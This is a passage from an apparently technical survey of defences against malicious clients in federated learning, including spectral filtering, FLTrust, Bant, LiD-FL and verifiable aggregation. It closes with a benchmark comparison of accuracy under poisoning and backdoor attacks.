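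σ² + (f/n)(1 − f/n)L².

With a million parameters, 20 percent malicious clients and a shift of 1σ per parameter, the shift's length L is 1,000σ and the variance along its direction is about 160,000σ². The server can find this direction with singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. It then measures how far each update lies along that direction, removes the most extreme ones, and repeats until no direction has unusual variance.

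This removes the factor √d from the worst-case error. Once the variance in every direction is down to the order of σ², any remaining malicious updates can have a shift L of at most about σ/√(f/n). They move the average by (f/n)L, or at most about σ√(f/n), whatever the number of parameters. In the example, this is about 0.45σ for the whole update, up to a constant factor, whereas the median moves by about 0.31σ in every parameter, or 310σ in total.

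The comparison assumes far more clients than parameters, which is never the case when training a large model. With 50 clients and a million parameters, chance alone produces a variance of about 20,000σ² in some direction, so the server has to accept variances much larger than σ². Groups of honest clients with different data also increase the variance in particular directions, and a strict filter would remove the smaller group.

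These methods also require a lot of computation. A table of the variances and covariances of a million parameters has 10¹² entries, and Karimireddy and colleagues estimate that the computation per round grows on the order of d², where d is the number of parameters. Practical versions therefore divide the parameters into chunks and filter each chunk separately. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) introduces HiDRA, an attack that exploits this shortcut by biasing every chunk at once. Each chunk may look acceptable on its own, but the errors add up. With 1,000 chunks that each admit an error of σ√(f/n), the total error can be √1000, or about 32, times as large. The paper shows by analysis and experiment that the bias comes close to the theoretical maximum and makes the model worse.

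Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed DnC (divide and conquer), a filter that reduces computation by examining only a random sample of the parameters. It was still slow in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, taking 735 times as long as plain averaging, compared with 15 to 53 times for Krum, the median and similar rules.

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with information from past rounds. It rests on the assumption that honest training moves the model mainly along a few directions, which the server can estimate from its last 50 or so aggregates. The server projects each new update onto these directions and runs Krum on the projections. It then discards any selected update whose component outside these directions is too large, and averages the other selected updates.

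Tripathi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with very heterogeneous data, comparing it with eight other defences against seven attacks. It was competitive against reversed updates and against two attacks designed to exploit its estimated directions. It had no consistent advantage over simpler rules against label flipping or Min-Max, because those malicious updates varied in the same directions as honest ones. Their version of Min-Max subtracts a fixed multiple of the honest updates' spread from the mean, so it is closer to the attack of Baruch and colleagues. They acknowledge that an adaptive attacker can imitate everything the method measures.

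The cutoff for components outside the main directions may also be too strict. The server sets it using past aggregates, which contain less noise than any single client's update because they are averages. Many honest updates could therefore exceed the cutoff.

A defence can also detect coordination by looking for too little variance among updates. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) gives each client one score for closeness to the others and another for the variation among its nearest neighbours, then multiplies the two. If f malicious clients send identical updates, as in the attack of Baruch and colleagues, their second score is zero and so is their weight. Ergisi and colleagues report that PRODIGY kept its accuracy on heterogeneous data in settings where other defences failed. It still requires an honest majority, and the server has to know f. Attackers could also add noise that makes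 their updates differ but cancels in the sum, as they can against FoolsGold.

### Data on the server

A server with clean data of its own has a standard of comparison that does not depend on the clients. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small dataset in every round and obtains its own update g₀. It gives each client's update gᵢ the trust score

max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)),

which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles or further apart. It then rescales every client's update to the length of g₀ and averages them using the scores as weights. Rescaling makes an enormous update harmless, and reversed updates count for nothing, even if most clients send them. FLTrust therefore does not need an honest majority.

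An attacker can still send updates that point partly in the right direction. Suppose honest updates are so noisy that their cosine with g₀ is about 0.1. An attacker with ten clients can average their honest updates, which removes much of the noise and raises the cosine to about 0.3. Rotating the average by 45 degrees in a harmful direction still leaves a cosine of about 0.22, more than twice that of an honest client. If there are 50 clients in total, the attacker's ten would hold 36 percent of the total weight instead of 20. Published attacks such as XFED have done less damage than this example might suggest.

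The server's dataset is harder to collect than the method implies. Liu, Shan and colleagues point out in *LiD-FL* that the model's performance depends heavily on whether this dataset is representative. If it contained no images of the digit 1, for example, the only client with 1s could get a score of zero. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues object in *Bant* that collecting a representative sample from all clients would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

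Their own defence, from the AAAI conference of 2026, also uses data on the server but measures losses instead of angles. For each client, the server calculates how much that client's update alone would reduce the loss on its data. The client's new weight is

(1 − β) × its old weight + β × its share of the total improvement,

where updates that raise the loss count as no improvement. The server also leaves those updates out of the current round, whatever weight their senders have built up. The old weight protects honest clients that have an occasional bad round. Since the server tests every update on its own, near-copies cannot cover for each other as they did when Fang and colleagues left out one client at a time.

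Molodtsov and colleagues prove that the method needs only one honest client in each round. Progress can be slow, because the main term of their bound grows with the ratio of all clients to honest clients, which is 20 when five out of 100 are honest. Two errors remain however long training lasts, one from differences between honest clients and one from the limited size of the server's dataset. The proof also requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. A second version, AutoBant, is meant to remove this restriction by weighting the clients' updates to minimise the loss of the combined update on the server's data.

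Neither FLTrust nor Bant protects much against backdoors. The server's clean data do not contain the attacker's trigger, so an update that improves the model on ordinary inputs can receive a high weight even if it also adds a backdoor.

### Several models instead of one

A server with neither an honest majority of clients nor data of its own can use list-decodable learning, which guarantees only that at least one model on a short list is good. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to federated learning in LiD-FL, presented at AAAI in 2025.

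The server keeps a list of q models. In each round, it sends a randomly chosen model to a randomly chosen client, which trains it and returns an update. The server adds the updated model to the list, so there are now q + 1. Every client then votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own data, and the server deletes the one with the fewest votes.

Suppose 30 percent of the clients are honest and q is 3. If the honest clients all vote for the same model, it has 30 percent of the votes. The malicious clients can eliminate it only by giving each of the other three models at least as many, which would take 90 percent of the votes, and they have only 70 percent. In general, q must be at least 1 divided by the honest share, rounded down, so a list of one model is enough when a majority of clients are honest. The server therefore needs a lower limit on the honest share, which it cannot know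 in a system that anyone can join.

Training is slow because a round is certain to help only if the server draws both the best model and an honest client. This happens in one round out of ten in the example, and in one out of a hundred with 10 percent honest clients and ten models. Liu and colleagues suggest using robust aggregation rules to produce several updates per round and report that this did better in a preliminary test.

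LiD-FL's convergence theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and similar data on all clients, and it guarantees convergence only to within an error that more rounds do not remove. Similar data also matter for the vote, because honest clients with different data might split their votes. In experiments with linear classifiers and small neural networks, LiD-FL withstood a malicious majority under various attacks. But voting on ordinary data cannot reveal a backdoor, so honest clients might well vote for a backdoored model if it is otherwise the most accurate.

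### What cryptographic proofs can check

All these defences assume that the server applies its rule honestly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and lets outsiders check the server's work without seeing any client's update.

Each client first publishes a commitment to its update, which hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later. The server compares each update with the sum of all updates, excludes those whose cosine similarity is below a threshold, and combines the rest in a weighted average. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the similarities, applied the threshold and formed the average correctly, using the updates to which the clients had committed. The proof reveals nothing else, including which clients the server excluded or how many, which deprives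 attackers of feedback about the threshold.

A proof of this kind can establish numerical properties of an update, such as its length or its similarity to a reference, but not that the client trained honestly or that the update is harmless. If a malicious update passes the similarity test, the server can produce a valid proof that it belonged in the average. Even a proof that the client carried out the prescribed training would not rule out poisoned data.

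The robustness therefore comes entirely from the similarity test, and Lesaignoux and colleagues still assume that at most half the clients are malicious. They chose a simple test partly because proving the sorting and comparisons in the median and Krum takes a lot of computation. In their experiments, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than 4 percent on average, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes. The server sees all the updates, so the method does not replace secure aggregation.

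### How the defences compare

Papers test their defences under different conditions, so their results are hard to compare. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran every attack against every defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with similar and heterogeneous data, and with clients that trained briefly or for longer between reports, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the untargeted attacks, when clients computed one gradient per round.

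| Defence | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, heterogeneous | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Centred clipping | 73.2 | 46.8 | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| Norm-bounding | 82.6 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 63.5 |
| FLAME | 94.4 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 51.7 |
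| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 52.3 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 |

When clients had similar data, the median, FLAME, DnC and FLTrust all did well. With heterogeneous data, only FLTrust did well on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. FoolsGold reached 81.1 percent on heterogeneous MNIST but did not run on CIFAR-10 with its settings. Centred clipping was hardly better than a plain average. When Zhang and colleagues raised the malicious share on MNIST from 10 to 48 percent, accuracy fell by about 35 percent under Krum and 20 percent under FLAME, but by only about 1 percent under FLTrust and DnC.

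The defences ranked differently against backdoors and other targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded 46.3 percent of the time under FLTrust, compared with 57.9 percent under plain averaging and 9.0 percent under Krum, so clean data on the server did little to stop them there. On MNIST, however, their success rate was lowest under FLTrust, at 18.8 percent.

FLTrust also had favourable conditions, because the server's data came from the same distribution as the clients' data. The attacks were mostly not adapted to the defences. Zhang and colleagues ran the version of Fang and colleagues' attack that targets Krum unchanged against all 17 defences. None of the attacks targeted FLTrust's score or the directions that DnC filters.

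Krum's 9.0 percent therefore makes it look stronger than it is. Fenaux and colleagues, also working on CIFAR-10, tailored backdoors to each defence and defeated Krum with one malicious client and FLAME with two.
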